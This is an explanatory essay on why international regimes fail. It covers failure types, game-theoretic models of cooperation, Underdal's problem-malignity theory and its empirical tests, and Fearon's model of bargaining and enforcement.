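# Why International Regimes Fail: Rival Explanations and How to Test Them

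## International regimes and the ways they fail

An international regime is the set of rules, procedures and organisations by which states govern one issue, such as trade, refugees or the ozone layer. Most regimes rest on a treaty. No world government enforces them, so a regime works only while enough states choose to cooperate, and often they do not. Talks break down, members withdraw, and secretariats stay open with little to do. Regimes also sometimes fail when every member obeys the rules but the problem still gets worse. Political scientists have studied regimes under that name since the 1970s and still disagree about why some fail.

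The old regime for the lower Danube combined an agreement, an organisation and a set of rules. The agreement was the 1856 Treaty of Paris, which created a commission to regulate shipping and engineering work on the river. The commission was the organisation, and it applied the rules to river traffic with its own ships, police and courts. The commission lasted until 1939, when, according to *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018), Russian expansion in Eastern Europe undermined Western control of the waterway.

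A regime can also outlast its organisation. States may abolish the organisation but keep its rules, or hand its work to a new body. When they closed the International Refugee Organization in 1952, the UN High Commissioner for Refugees carried on many of its activities.

Scholars have never settled how much states must write down before a regime exists. The political scientist Stephen Krasner's influential definition covers "implicit or explicit principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures" on which states' expectations converge. *Theories of International Regimes* (Haggard and Simmons 1987) places this definition between a looser usage, under which any regular pattern of behaviour points to a regime, and a stricter one, under which a regime is a multilateral agreement with explicit rules. The choice of definition affects which arrangements can count as failed regimes. Between 1945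 and 1970, a few large companies, the producing countries' own laws and occasional American intervention governed the oil market. Some writers called this an oil regime, although states never set up a formal one. Haggard and Simmons object that market structure and American power explain what happened without the label. The stricter usage has a practical advantage for studying failure because an explicit agreement has a date and a text, so researchers can check whether states kept it.

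### Rules, behaviour and results

A regime can succeed at one level and fail at the next. Young (2011), in *Effectiveness of international environmental regimes*, separates outputs (the regulations and machinery that put a regime into practice) from outcomes (the changes in behaviour that follow). A third level, impacts, covers changes in the problem itself. In a fishing treaty, the output is a catch quota, the outcome is a smaller catch, and the impact is a recovering stock. In one set of 37 environmental cases that Young cites, half of the regimes changed behaviour, but only 35 per cent played a significant part in solving the problem.

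Compliance is the match between what a state does and what a rule requires, whatever the state's reason. Effectiveness is how far the regime changes behaviour or reduces the problem, compared with what would have happened without it. A regime can have one without the other. If ten states sign a treaty that caps each one's emissions of a pollutant at 100 tonnes, when cheaper technology was already bringing each of them down to 90, all ten comply but the treaty has not reduced emissions. If the cap were 50 instead and the states managed to get down only to 70, all ten would be in breach, but the treaty would have cut emissions by 20 tonnes per state.

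Sceptics suspect that many real treaties are of this empty kind. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, cites a line of research which holds that states join only organisations whose rules reflect what they would have done anyway. Some analysts argue that this is true of the ozone regime, the usual example of success, because countries cut their use of ozone-destroying chemicals voluntarily. Young reports that argument but still considers the regime a success, partly because detailed case studies trace its influence.

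Even when governments comply with a regime's rules, the results can disappoint if they shift the unwanted conduct into areas the rules do not cover. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main post-war trade treaty, negotiators had almost eliminated tariffs as an important barrier by the end of the 1960s. According to Haggard and Simmons, this exposed other kinds of trade barrier and even encouraged them.

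### Five kinds of failure

Some regimes never come into being. In the later 1950s, the members of the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation (OEEC), which had coordinated Marshall Plan aid, negotiated over a European free trade area but failed to agree (Gray 2026, *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*). Such failures are easy to overlook because they leave no organisation to count.

Other regimes collapse, as the League of Nations did. The United States never joined. Japan left over its conflict with China in Manchuria, Nazi Germany left in the same year, and Italy followed in 1937. The League expelled the Soviet Union for invading Finland. It still formally existed after the Second World War, but its members dissolved it in 1946. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, find that the members preferred building the United Nations to reviving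 an organisation with the League's record and enemies.

A regime may instead continue to exist formally while doing almost nothing. The Arab Maghreb Union, an economic agreement among five North African states, went dormant four months after its founding in the late 1980s. Its meetings stopped in 1994, when Libya refused to take over the presidency, and a summit in 2001 collapsed when the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away. Gray records a full meeting in 2012, the first in eighteen years. Dijkstra and Debre date the last plenary to 2007 and list the union as dead, though they note that its secretariat still exists.

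Capture occurs when a narrow group, often the actors the regime should restrain, steers it away from its public purpose. It is harder to document than collapse because a captured body goes on meeting and publishing. The League in its last years is at least a plausible instance. It was meant to provide collective security by resisting aggressors on behalf of all members. Yet when Italy attacked Ethiopia, Britain and France dealt with Rome bilaterally to keep its goodwill against Germany, and the historian James Barros described the League's secretary-general, Joseph Avenol, as the great powers' "unofficial agent". One can also read the episode as plain weakness. An institution can fail in both ways, and the label then depends on which failure one thinks came first.

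Finally, a regime can function but still be too weak to solve its problem. States have met, reported and signed further agreements under the UN climate convention since 1992, but the climate has kept warming. In 2011, Young counted the climate regime among the relative failures and described its growth as arrested development.

### Counting the dead and the inactive

Nobody has a count of failed regimes. What researchers have counted is organisations, and the answers depend heavily on what they accept as death.

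Eilstrup-Sangiovanni covers the longest period, studying 561 organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005. Each had at least three member states, a permanent headquarters or secretariat, and regular meetings and budgets. By 2015, 218 (39 per cent) had ceased to exist, about half of these within twenty years of their founding. Successors replaced 61 of the 218, and another 40 merged with other organisations or were absorbed by them, so in nearly half the cases some of the cooperation probably continued elsewhere. Members dissolved 58 outright. Another 48 fell into disuse, defined as more than ten years without a sign of activity, and four reached the end of a fixed-term treaty.

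Large international organisations die less often than small ones. Dijkstra and Debre class an organisation as major if it has ever included half the world's states, has strong powers such as adjudication, or employs at least fifty staff. In a standard dataset of 534 organisations, 10 per cent of the major ones had died, against 33 per cent of the minor ones. They argue that big organisations are harder to replace, have built up more of value, and have officials who are better able to fight for them. The exact rate is uncertain. After checking the entries by hand, they raised the number of dead major organisations from 16 to 21, which would put the share nearer 14 per cent, but one of the 21, a commission that protects the river Moselle, turned out to have a functioning secretariat in Trier.

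Death rates don't identify organisations that survive without achieving much, which Gray calls zombies. Gray counts an organisation as alive if it meets at least once a year and makes some progress towards its mandate. A zombie operates semi-regularly but falls short of its goals, and a dead organisation never meets and shows no visible activity. Among 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, about 52 per cent were alive, 38 per cent were zombies and 10 per cent were dead.

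To sort them, Gray first estimated how much the members of each organisation should trade with one another, based on the size of their economies, the distance between them, and ties such as a shared border or language. Gray classed an active organisation as a zombie if its members traded less than predicted. This test is workable for bodies that exist to promote trade, but it is crude because it ignores their other work. The Economic Community of West African States, for example, did little for trade, then turned to security in 1990 and built what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping structure.

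Inactivity is not always failure. After the free trade talks failed, the OEEC kept meeting but achieved little, and its members used those meetings to turn it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in 1961. In the 2026 brief, Gray replaces the three categories with four states (life, stagnation, change and decline), which analysts identify from trends in an organisation's meetings and activities. None of the four measures how well the organisation does its job. Counts of dead or zombie organisations also miss the regimes that states never agreed to create, and they don't reliably identify those that are captured or merely weak.

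### Four games

Much of the argument about why regimes fail depends on what states want before they negotiate. Four simple games from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, show the main possibilities. Each has two states, A and B. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* describes both sides as choosing at once, knowing each other's preferences but not each other's choice. The numbers below rank the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first in each cell. "Defect" means to refuse to cooperate or to break a promise to cooperate.

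In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each state does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The name comes from two suspects whom the police question separately. Each does better by informing on the other, but when both inform, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet. Two states that overfish a shared stock are in the same position.

| Prisoner's Dilemma | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
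| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so in a single round both defect and get 2, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. A promise to cooperate does not help unless there is a penalty for breaking it.

When states need to coordinate but have conflicting interests, they disagree over the terms. For example, two states may need a common technical standard, but A prefers standard X and B prefers standard Y.

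| Coordination with conflicting interests | B adopts X | B adopts Y |
|---|---|---|
| A adopts X | 4, 3 | 2, 2 |
| A adopts Y | 1, 1 | 3, 4 |

Two states may prefer different common standards, but both are better off with either one than with none. Once both have adopted the same standard, neither gains by switching alone, so the agreement needs little policing. Before that, however, each may hold out for the standard it prefers, and they may end up without a common one.

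Assurance, or the stag hunt, is a problem of trust. Oye (1985) retells the story behind it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*. Hunters surround a stag, and all will eat well if everyone stays in place. If one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes, and those who stayed go hungry.

| Assurance (stag hunt) | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

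Here both states' first choice is mutual cooperation, so neither wants to cheat a partner that cooperates. A state defects only if it fears that the other will.

In Deadlock, both states prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation. In Oye's example, the United States and the Soviet Union would both rather have an arms race than arms control.

| Deadlock | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
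| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

When states have no shared interest in cooperating, a situation known as Deadlock, even a well-designed treaty cannot make them cooperate. Oye therefore repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice to suspect Deadlock when states are in conflict, before asking why they missed a chance to cooperate. Apparent success can be misleading too, because if no state gains by defecting in the first place, which Oye calls Harmony, states will comply fully with a treaty that does not change their behavior.

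Two rivals that keep building missiles could be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a stag hunt or Deadlock, and an observer cannot tell which from their behaviour alone. Reliable inspection might be enough to end the race in a stag hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it would have to come with some penalty for cheating, and in Deadlock it would accomplish nothing until preferences changed.

### Six explanations and their remedies

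The wider debate has the same difficulty. Its six competing explanations can overlap in a given case, but they lead to different advice.

| Why the regime fails | What would help |
|---|---|
| States' interests conflict so sharply (a "malign" problem) that no agreement strong enough to matter is within reach. | Change the incentives first, for instance with cheaper technology, or aim lower. |
| A worthwhile deal exists, but states cannot settle on its terms or cannot stop one another from breaking it. | Side payments, monitoring and credible penalties. |
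| No state or coalition will bear the cost of starting the regime and holding it together. | Recruit a leader, or assemble a group that can act as one. |
| Governments or publics stop believing that the institution has the right to rule. | Fairer rules and a wider say in making them. |
| A narrow group steers the regime to its own benefit. | Independent staff, open proceedings and limits on insiders' influence. |
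| The drafters chose the wrong rules, members or procedures for a problem that states could have solved. | Redesign. |

Misdiagnosing why a regime fails can waste years of diplomacy. Gray describes an organisation that keeps meeting but produces little. If its members are unwilling to authorise anything serious, neither a new charter nor a bigger budget will change their minds. If they do want action but the secretariat lacks the people or skills to deliver it, the organisation needs staff and money, and another round of treaty talks would only delay them.

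## The view that some problems are too hard

Some analysts think some regimes fail because the problems states gave them were too hard. In their view, governments whose interests clash sharply enough will sign only a treaty too weak to matter, and better diplomats or drafting would not help much. *Regime Effectiveness*, an analysis from the Fridtjof Nansen Institute in Norway, attributes the climate regime's poor results mainly to the "very malign" nature of the problem and only partly to the treaty's design.

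The term "malign" comes from the Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal. He worked out the fullest version of the argument in *Environmental Regime Effectiveness*, which Miles (2002) wrote with him and four other colleagues. The opposite of a malign problem is a benign one, in which states' interests largely coincide. Most real problems fall somewhere in between, and Underdal names three things that make them more malign.

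### What makes a problem malign

One source of difficulty is a gap between what benefits a single state and what benefits the group, which Underdal calls incongruity. Suppose ten states fish the same stock. An extra boat earns 10 for the state that sends it, but reduces the value of the ten states' future catches by 30, or 3 each. The sender gains 7 and the group loses 20 overall. Every state has the same incentive, so all ten send a boat, and each ends up 20 worse off because it earns 10 and loses 30.

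More generally, if an action brings a benefit *b* to the state that takes it and spreads a cost *c* evenly over *n* states, the state gains whenever *b* is greater than *c/n*, but the group gains only when *b* is greater than *c*. When *b* is between *c/n* and *c*, states will do things that hurt them all, as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with more than two players. This range widens as the number of states grows.

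The ten fishing states are at least in the same position. Each causes harm and suffers it, so each can gain from mutual restraint. A problem is asymmetric when some states cause it and others bear it. For example, French potash mines in Alsace discharged salt into the Rhine for decades, which made the water salty for the Dutch downstream. France had little reason to sign a treaty that merely obliged it to stop. Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues report in *Intergovernmental Institutions* that negotiations go more easily among states that both cause and suffer a problem than between upstream polluters and downstream victims. Agreement is still possible in asymmetric cases if the victims can pay. In 1911, Russia and the United States, which owned the islands where fur seals bred, agreed to pay Canada and Japan to stop hunting the seals at sea.

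Cleavages matter when states face each other over several questions at once. If Australia and Japan disagreed about fishing quotas but agreed about inspection, each would have a reason to keep the other's goodwill. They have had no such agreement over whaling, where they have opposed each other on the commercial ban, on a sanctuary in the Southern Ocean, and on whaling for research, which Australia challenged at the International Court of Justice in 2010. Underdal calls such cleavages cumulative. The same side loses every time and may eventually leave, as Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019.

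Underdal treats uncertainty separately from conflicting interests, because states with compatible interests may still not understand their problem. For example, if nobody knows how many tuna are left, states can't tell what quota would save them.

The second half of the theory is problem-solving capacity, which has three components: the institutional setting (for instance, whether members can decide by majority and how active the secretariat is), the distribution of power between states that press for stronger rules ("pushers") and states that resist them ("laggards"), and the skill and energy of informal leaders. Underdal therefore considers a problem too hard only relative to the capacity that states bring to it, so even a malign problem is not necessarily hopeless.

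### Other ways to sort problems

Underdal's scale runs from easy to hard. Other scholars sort problems by kind, which matters because two equally hard problems may need different treatment.

In the early 1980s, Arthur Stein separated coordination problems from collaboration problems, which resemble the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duncan Snidal drew a similar contrast. In 1992, Lisa Martin added suasion, in which one powerful state gains by cooperating whatever the others do, and the others take advantage of this. During the Cold War, for example, the United States wanted to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union and was ready to restrict its exports even if its allies kept selling. In the table below, A is the United States, B is an ally, and 4 is again the best result.

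| Suasion | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| A defects | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |

A cooperates, B sells, and A gets its second choice. B has no reason within the game to change course, so A has to threaten B, pay it, or link the issue to something else B wants.

Mitchell (2006), in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, uses a version of this scheme to predict what treaties will contain. He predicts that states will monitor each other closely where there is a temptation to cheat, use sanctions for collaboration problems, and use rewards for upstream-downstream problems. He also expects compliance to be highest for coordination problems, lower for collaboration problems, and lowest for upstream-downstream problems. This ranking roughly matches Underdal's, but the kind of problem is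 more useful to a negotiator than a malignity score, because a high score is a sign of trouble but doesn't show whether the solution is inspectors or money.

Volker Rittberger and Michael Zürn, who studied relations between East and West during the Cold War, looked instead at what the parties were fighting about. They thought conflicts over values, such as whether a government may jail its critics, were the least likely to produce a regime. Conflicts over goods that each side values by comparison with the other's share, such as missiles, were the next hardest. Conflicts over means, in which both sides want the same end but disagree about how to reach it, were easier. The easiest were conflicts over goods that each side values regardless of the other's share, such as fish or clean water, because both sides can be satisfied at once.

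In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett asks how countries' efforts combine to supply public goods. For some goods, only the total effort matters. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it comes from, so every country can leave the cuts to others. For other goods, the result depends on the weakest link. Smallpox could have spread again from any country where the virus still circulated, so vaccinators had to stop it everywhere. They contained the last natural outbreak in Somalia in 1977. For still other goods, the single best effort is enough. For example, one country with suitable rockets could deflect an asteroid.

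Suppose three states make efforts of 5, 3 and 1. The result is 9 if efforts add up, 1 if it depends on the weakest link, and 5 if it depends on the best effort. One more unit of effort from the least active state improves the result only in the first two cases, while one more from the most active state improves it only in the first and third. Barrett's scheme shows whose behaviour has to change, which neither a malignity score nor a two-player game does. It also shows why some problems with many parties are fairly tractable. A capable state would act against an approaching asteroid even if nobody else contributed, and rich countries had good reason to pay for smallpox vaccination in poor ones.

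These classifications can give different results for a single case. While whaling states argued over how many whales they could safely take, they had an ordinary collaboration problem about a shared stock. Once other governments objected to killing whales at all, it became a conflict over values as well. The problem changed because the parties saw the same whales and ships differently. Mitchell and colleagues argue more generally that environmental problems are partly social constructions, because governments must first accept that something is a problem and that it calls for international action.

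### Scoring difficulty

The Oslo-Seattle project, the research behind the 2002 book, tested these ideas by scoring the difficulty of real problems. It covered 14 regimes, 12 of them environmental. The other two dealt with satellite communications and nuclear weapons. The team split the regimes into components, and into periods before and after major changes, which gave 44 cases. The success rates that Young cites come from the 37 usable ones. Experts wrote case studies, which the team turned into scores. For malignity, the team judged how the parties themselves had seen the problem, from 1 (predominantly benign) to 4 (strongly malign).

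The team scored success by two standards. The first was behavioural change caused by the regime. The second, problem-solving, is stricter because it measures how close the regime came to the collective optimum, the outcome at which no party can gain more without another losing.

A second project, the International Regimes Database, covers 23 environmental regimes, which its researchers divided into 92 elements. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded 80 of these elements, and one expert coded the other 12. The project treats each coding as an observation, for a total of 172. Because most of these observations are pairs describing the same element, the total makes the database look larger than it is and tends to make results look more statistically certain than they are.

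*The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, 2011) applies the same analyses to both datasets. The collaboration is useful because it pairs Underdal, who built the theory, with Young, who believes that design often matters more than difficulty.

The best-known result comes from Underdal's earlier work on the Oslo-Seattle cases. The odds of a significant or major improvement in behaviour were 19 to 1 (95 per cent) when a high-capacity system dealt with a fairly well understood, non-malign problem, and 1 to 8 (11 per cent) when a low-capacity system dealt with a malign and poorly understood one. The gap is large, but capacity, malignity and uncertainty all differ between the two situations, so we can't tell from the odds how much of it is due to malignity. The odds are also sensitive to how single cases are coded. If the 19 to 1 comes from twenty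 cases, recoding one success as a failure would cut it to 9 to 1.

Breitmeier and colleagues tried to separate the influences with partial correlations, which measure how closely two things move together once the influence of a third is removed. Like other correlations, they run from −1 to 1. The table shows averages across runs that each removed the influence of one other factor. The two outcomes from the International Regimes Database measure how much the regime itself contributed to compliance and to changes in the problem.

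| Outcome | Uncertainty | Malignity |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural change (Oslo-Seattle) | −0.36 | −0.11 |
| Problem-solving (Oslo-Seattle) | −0.31 | −0.12 |
| Compliance (International Regimes Database) | −0.30 | −0.27 |
| Problem change (International Regimes Database) | −0.20 | −0.31 |

In the Oslo-Seattle cases, malignity alone makes little difference, and none of its correlations is distinguishable from chance. Uncertainty has about three times the weight. In the larger database, malignity has a stronger negative effect, and it outweighs uncertainty for problem change.

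The results change again in logistic regression, which simultaneously estimates the effects of several factors on the odds of success. In the basic model for the International Regimes Database, each step up the uncertainty scale multiplied the odds of high compliance by about 0.14, while each step up the malignity scale multiplied them by 0.95, which is almost no effect. For problem change, neither factor had a clear effect when the researchers entered them as separate variables. When they combined the two into one variable, each step multiplied the odds of success by between 0.22 and 0.42, depending on the other variables in the model.

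So malignity seems to do most of its harm when uncertainty is also high. Underdal had already found this in the Oslo-Seattle cases, where good knowledge softened the effect of malignity, while high malignity and high uncertainty together were what Breitmeier and colleagues call a "lethal" combination. One plausible reason is that a state that wants to keep fishing can dispute the stock estimates while they are uncertain, but needs another excuse once they are reliable.

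I would be cautious about the word "lethal", though. Adding the scores for two factors can show that they matter jointly, but not that each makes the other worse. The combined variable also had no statistically clear effect in the Oslo-Seattle regressions. In the larger database, the two factors seemed to reinforce each other's effect on problem change but not on compliance.

If the pattern is real, it is good news for negotiators, because uncertainty is easier to reduce than a conflict of interests. In the Oslo-Seattle data, a regime's contribution to knowledge had a partial correlation of 0.59 with behavioural change, higher than that of any other factor compared. Some of this correlation may arise because a regime that already works can attract money for research. In the larger database, the link between contribution to knowledge and compliance was weaker, at 0.28.

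The regressions also show that the theory leaves much unexplained. In the Oslo-Seattle cases, institutional capacity was the best predictor of problem-solving, and a power advantage for pushers was among the better predictors of behavioural change. In the International Regimes Database, the most reliable predictor of both outcomes was how deep and dense a regime's rules were, meaning roughly how demanding and detailed. However, states may agree on such rules mainly where they were willing to act anyway. Legally binding rules were associated with smaller contributions to solving the problem.

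Uncertainty, malignity, voting rules and the balance of power together predicted compliance correctly in 73 per cent of cases, and adding the depth of the rules raised the figure to 87 per cent. The same four factors predicted problem change correctly in only 63 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent by chance. Difficulty and capacity seem to predict whether states will obey a regime better than they predict whether it will help.

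### Did the coders know too much?

Analysts can't use a problem's difficulty to explain a regime's failure if they inferred the difficulty from the failure. Climate change is easy to describe as malign once we know that the climate talks stalled. Ozone depletion now has a reputation as an easy problem, partly because its treaty worked, but chemical companies fought controls on their products for years before the treaty.

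The Oslo-Seattle method is open to this suspicion. The team first studied how effective each regime had been and then used those studies to score the difficulty of the problem, so the scorers already knew the outcome. The experts who coded regimes for the International Regimes Database were specialists in those regimes and must have known the outcomes too.

Defenders can point out that Underdal defines malignity by the parties' interests, not by what happened later, so an analyst can establish who pollutes, who suffers and what a clean-up would cost before any talks begin. The coders also did not treat every malign problem as a failure, since regimes in both datasets did well on some of them.

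The weak correlations are a better defence against the charge of coder bias. If the Oslo-Seattle coders had rated problems as more malign because the regimes failed, malignity and failure would be strongly correlated, but they are barely correlated. This mostly rules out that bias, but it also weakens the theory that malign problems make regimes fail. The defence is weaker for the International Regimes Database, where the correlations are larger.

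Breitmeier and colleagues also compared scores for regimes that appear in both datasets but were coded by different people. They found no systematic difference in the malignity scores, although the two groups of coders often disagreed about who held the power. This eases concern about careless coding more than concern about hindsight, which both groups had. A better test would give coders only documents from before the treaty was signed, but Breitmeier and colleagues don't report doing this.

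### Could malignity matter more than the numbers suggest?

There are three reasons to think so. First, the datasets contain only problems on which states concluded a binding agreement. If some problems are so malign that states never conclude one, the most telling cases are missing, and malignity will look less harmful than it is.

The Oslo-Seattle dataset also has only 35 cases. With so few, a measured correlation of −0.11 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to +0.2, so the result does not rule out a substantial effect.

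Finally, malignity may work partly by increasing uncertainty. Mitchell and colleagues observe that scientific uncertainty in the climate debate depends as much on politics, and on who would bear the costs, as on the science. If conflicting interests lead governments and companies to cast doubt on the evidence, an analyst who controls for uncertainty underestimates the effect of malignity.

I find the point about missing cases the strongest of the three, but it means that the existing datasets can't test the claim that some problems are too hard for any serious agreement, because the evidence lies outside them. Researchers would need to study negotiations that produced no agreement, and score how hard each problem was without knowing that the negotiations had failed.

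### One score for several things

Mitchell mainly objects to the malignity score itself. A single score is useful for estimating how hard a problem is, but it can't be used to predict what kind of treaty states will write, because it merges incentives, asymmetries and cleavages. It also leaves out relevant features of the activities and countries involved. Edith Brown Weiss and Harold Jacobson listed at least sixteen such features in another comparative study of environmental treaties. One is the number of actors. A limited number of factories made the chemicals that destroy ozone, whereas millions of people could trade illegally in endangered species, and that alone makes the wildlife treaty much harder to enforce.

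Underdal accepted that the distinction is simple and defended it on empirical grounds. The small size of the dataset partly supports this defence. If malignity had just three parts, each either present or absent, and the researchers coded uncertainty and capacity in the same way, the 37 cases would be spread across 32 possible combinations. Most combinations would hold one case or none, so it is better to estimate one rough effect than to report five that the data cannot support.

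Even so, combining different measures of malignity can change the answer. The International Regimes Database bases its malignity score on how incompatible the parties' interests were and how strong their incentives to defect were. When Breitmeier and colleagues measured malignity by incompatible interests, pushers' power went with better compliance mainly on malign problems. When they measured it by incentives to defect, the pattern reversed. The combined score alone would have obscured both results.

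### Regimes that worked and then declined

The theory is worst at predicting decline. Breitmeier and colleagues took difficulty and capacity, added the best other predictor from each dataset, and tested whether changes in these factors could predict when a regime would become more or less effective. The model predicted improvement fairly well, but it missed every decline that occurred, and none of the declines it predicted happened. The test is rough, because it assumes that any change in the score should change the result, and the Oslo-Seattle part covers only 19 transitions. Even so, the missed declines are a problem for anyone using the model to explain why regimes fail.

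Perhaps difficulty can explain why a regime never became strong but not why a strong one fell apart. Young lists the fur seal regime among those that succeeded for a time and then declined or collapsed. It lapsed in 1984, when the United States failed to ratify an extension after animal-protection groups had objected to killing the seals at all. A defender of Underdal could reply that the problem had become more malign, because a quarrel over shares had turned into one over values. That is quite possibly right, but the evidence has to come from something other than the collapse, such as what campaigners and senators were saying beforehand.

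## The view that states cannot agree on terms or enforce them

States sometimes fail to cooperate even when a deal would benefit all of them. In December 1990, negotiators met in Brussels to finish the Uruguay Round of trade talks. The United States and the European Community both stood to gain from an agreement, but they disagreed about who should make concessions on farm subsidies. Each waited for the other to back down, and the meeting collapsed. They missed another deadline in June 1993 before they settled.

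States face a bargaining problem when several deals would each leave all of them better off than no deal, but they rank those deals differently. Once they have a deal, they may face an enforcement problem, in which each would gain in the short run by breaking it. Analysts who trace failed regimes to these two problems are more hopeful than those who blame malign interests, because side payments, inspectors and credible penalties might rescue many agreements.

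Stein and Snidal distinguished coordination from collaboration. In their view, states that shared out radio frequencies mainly had to agree on terms, while states that limited missiles mainly had to stop cheating. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon objects that governments nearly always face both problems. An arms or trade treaty can be written in many ways, so states must first bargain over which version to adopt, and most such treaties then give them some reason to cheat. He models the two problems in sequence, with bargaining first and enforcement second.

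### Haggling first, cheating later

Fearon's model has two states and two possible deals, *x* and *y*. State 1 prefers *x* and state 2 prefers *y*, perhaps because state 2 would have to open its market wider under *x*. Both would rather have either deal than none. In the first stage, each state holds out for its favourite until one gives in. In the second stage, they play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each can keep the deal or break it. The values in the last column below are illustrative.

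| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *x*, *y* | State 1's yearly gain under each deal (state 2 gains 1 − *x* or 1 − *y*) | 0.7, 0.3 |
| *z* | State 1's yearly gain under whichever deal the states adopt | 0.7 or 0.3 |
| *a* | A state's yearly gain from cheating while the other complies | 1.5 |
| *b* | The yearly loss of a state that complies while the other cheats | more than 1.5 |
| *c*₁, *c*₂ | Each state's yearly loss when neither cooperates, during the haggling or after a deal breaks down | 0.2 each |
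| Δ | The detection lag: how many years a state can cheat before the other responds | |
| *r* | The discount rate: how steeply states mark down later payoffs | 0.10 or 0.02 |

A state with a low *r* values later payoffs almost as much as present ones. Political scientists call this a long shadow of the future.

Starting with the second stage is easiest, because what states expect there affects how they bargain. The yearly payoffs are below, with state 1's first.

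| Enforcement stage | State 2 complies | State 2 cheats |
|---|---|---|
| State 1 complies | *z*, 1 − *z* | −*b*, *a* |
| State 1 cheats | *a*, −*b* | −*c*₁, −*c*₂ |

Fearon assumes a harsh punishment, under which both states stop cooperating for good as soon as either notices a breach. If state 1 keeps the deal, it gains *z* every year, and that stream is worth *z*/*r* today. If it cheats, it gains *a* a year until state 2 responds and then loses *c*₁ a year for ever. The value of cheating is therefore

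[*a*(1 − e^(−*r*Δ)) − *c*₁e^(−*r*Δ)] / *r*

where e^(−*r*Δ) is the weight that the state gives to a payoff Δ years away. State 1 complies if *z*/*r* is at least as large as this, which rearranges to *r*Δ ≤ ln((*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)). State 2 makes the same comparison with 1 − *z* in place of *z*. A deal lasts only if both comply, so the stricter of the two limits decides:

*r*Δ ≤ min[ ln((*a* + *c*₁)/(*a* − *z*)), ln((*a* + *c*₂)/(*a* − 1 + *z*)) ]

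Under deal *x*, the limit is ln(1.7/0.8), or about 0.75, for state 1 and ln(1.7/1.2), or about 0.35, for state 2. State 2 gains less from the deal, so it has less to lose by breaking it. With a discount rate of 0.10, the deal survives as long as state 1 can detect and answer a breach within about 3.5 years. An even split would survive a lag of about 5.3 years, so uneven deals need better monitoring. They are especially fragile when the disadvantaged state can manage well without an agreement, because a low *c* also lowers the limit.

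The first stage is a war of attrition, in which waiting is costly and whoever waits longer gets the better deal. Suppose that state 1 is deciding whether to hold out a little longer. While it waits, it goes without the 0.3 a year that it could have by accepting *y*, and it keeps losing 0.2 a year, so waiting costs it 0.5 a year. If state 2 gives in, state 1 gains the difference between the deals for ever. That prize is worth (*x* − *y*)/*r*, which is 4 when *r* is 0.10. The cost and the expected benefit of waiting balance if state 2 gives in at a rate of 0.125 a year, because 0.125 × 4 = 0.5. State 2 is in the mirror-image position. One state or the other therefore gives in at a combined rate of 0.25 a year, and the average wait is four years. In general, if neither side gives in at the outset, the expected delay is

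(*x* − *y*) / (*r*[1 + *c*₁ + *c*₂ − (*x* − *y*)])

The table shows what happens when the states become more patient.

| Discount rate | Longest tolerable detection lag | Expected delay before agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 3.5 years | 4 years |
| 0.02 | about 17 years | 20 years |

Earlier theorists of cooperation had stressed the effect shown in the middle column. States that care about the future will not risk a valuable relationship for a quick gain, so patience helps to sustain agreements. Fearon added the effect shown in the last column. At the lower discount rate, the gain from winning the argument rises from 4 to 20, but a state still loses only 0.5 by waiting another year, so both states bargain harder.

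The states themselves would judge the longer delay no worse than the shorter one. At either discount rate, they lose about 29 per cent of the gains from an immediate agreement, because patient states mind waiting less. But the model leaves out anything that gets worse during the delay. If the states are arguing over fishing quotas, for example, the fish stock may decline for twenty years instead of four.

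### How far the model can be trusted

The four-year and twenty-year figures are a worst case. The model has many equilibria, meaning sets of strategies in which neither state would gain by changing its own strategy alone, and in some of them one state gives in at once. Bargaining is also shorter when the states are fighting over something small compared with what they lose by waiting. In Fearon's example, the winner's deal is 20 per cent better than the loser's and the discount rate is 10 per cent. Even in the slowest equilibrium, the states then agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. Fearon predicts only that some patient states will get stuck bargaining where the older theory predicted cooperation.

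In the basic model, each state also knows what the other loses by waiting. In a second version, each state knows only its own losses. States that lose less by waiting then hold out longer, which proves that their losses are lower. The expected delay still rises in proportion to 1/*r*, so the main result doesn't depend on full information.

The argument depends more heavily on the assumption that only two deals are possible, though real negotiators can usually propose something in between. When Fearon lets states make any offer, he finds no clear result. If states know each other's position, they typically agree at once, whatever the discount rate. If they don't, some equilibria involve long delays among patient states and others quick agreement.

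Some issues come close to having only two possible deals. *All or Nothing* (Urpelainen 2009) studies cases where splitting the difference destroys much of what the parties want. Suppose a whole island is worth 1 to either claimant, but half is worth only 0.25 because it is hard to defend or farm. Both would rather toss a coin for the whole island, which is worth 0.5 to each on average, than split it. Technical standards can work the same way, since a blend of two incompatible standards may be worse than either. States may then fight over whose version to adopt, or settle on a diluted compromise that does little.

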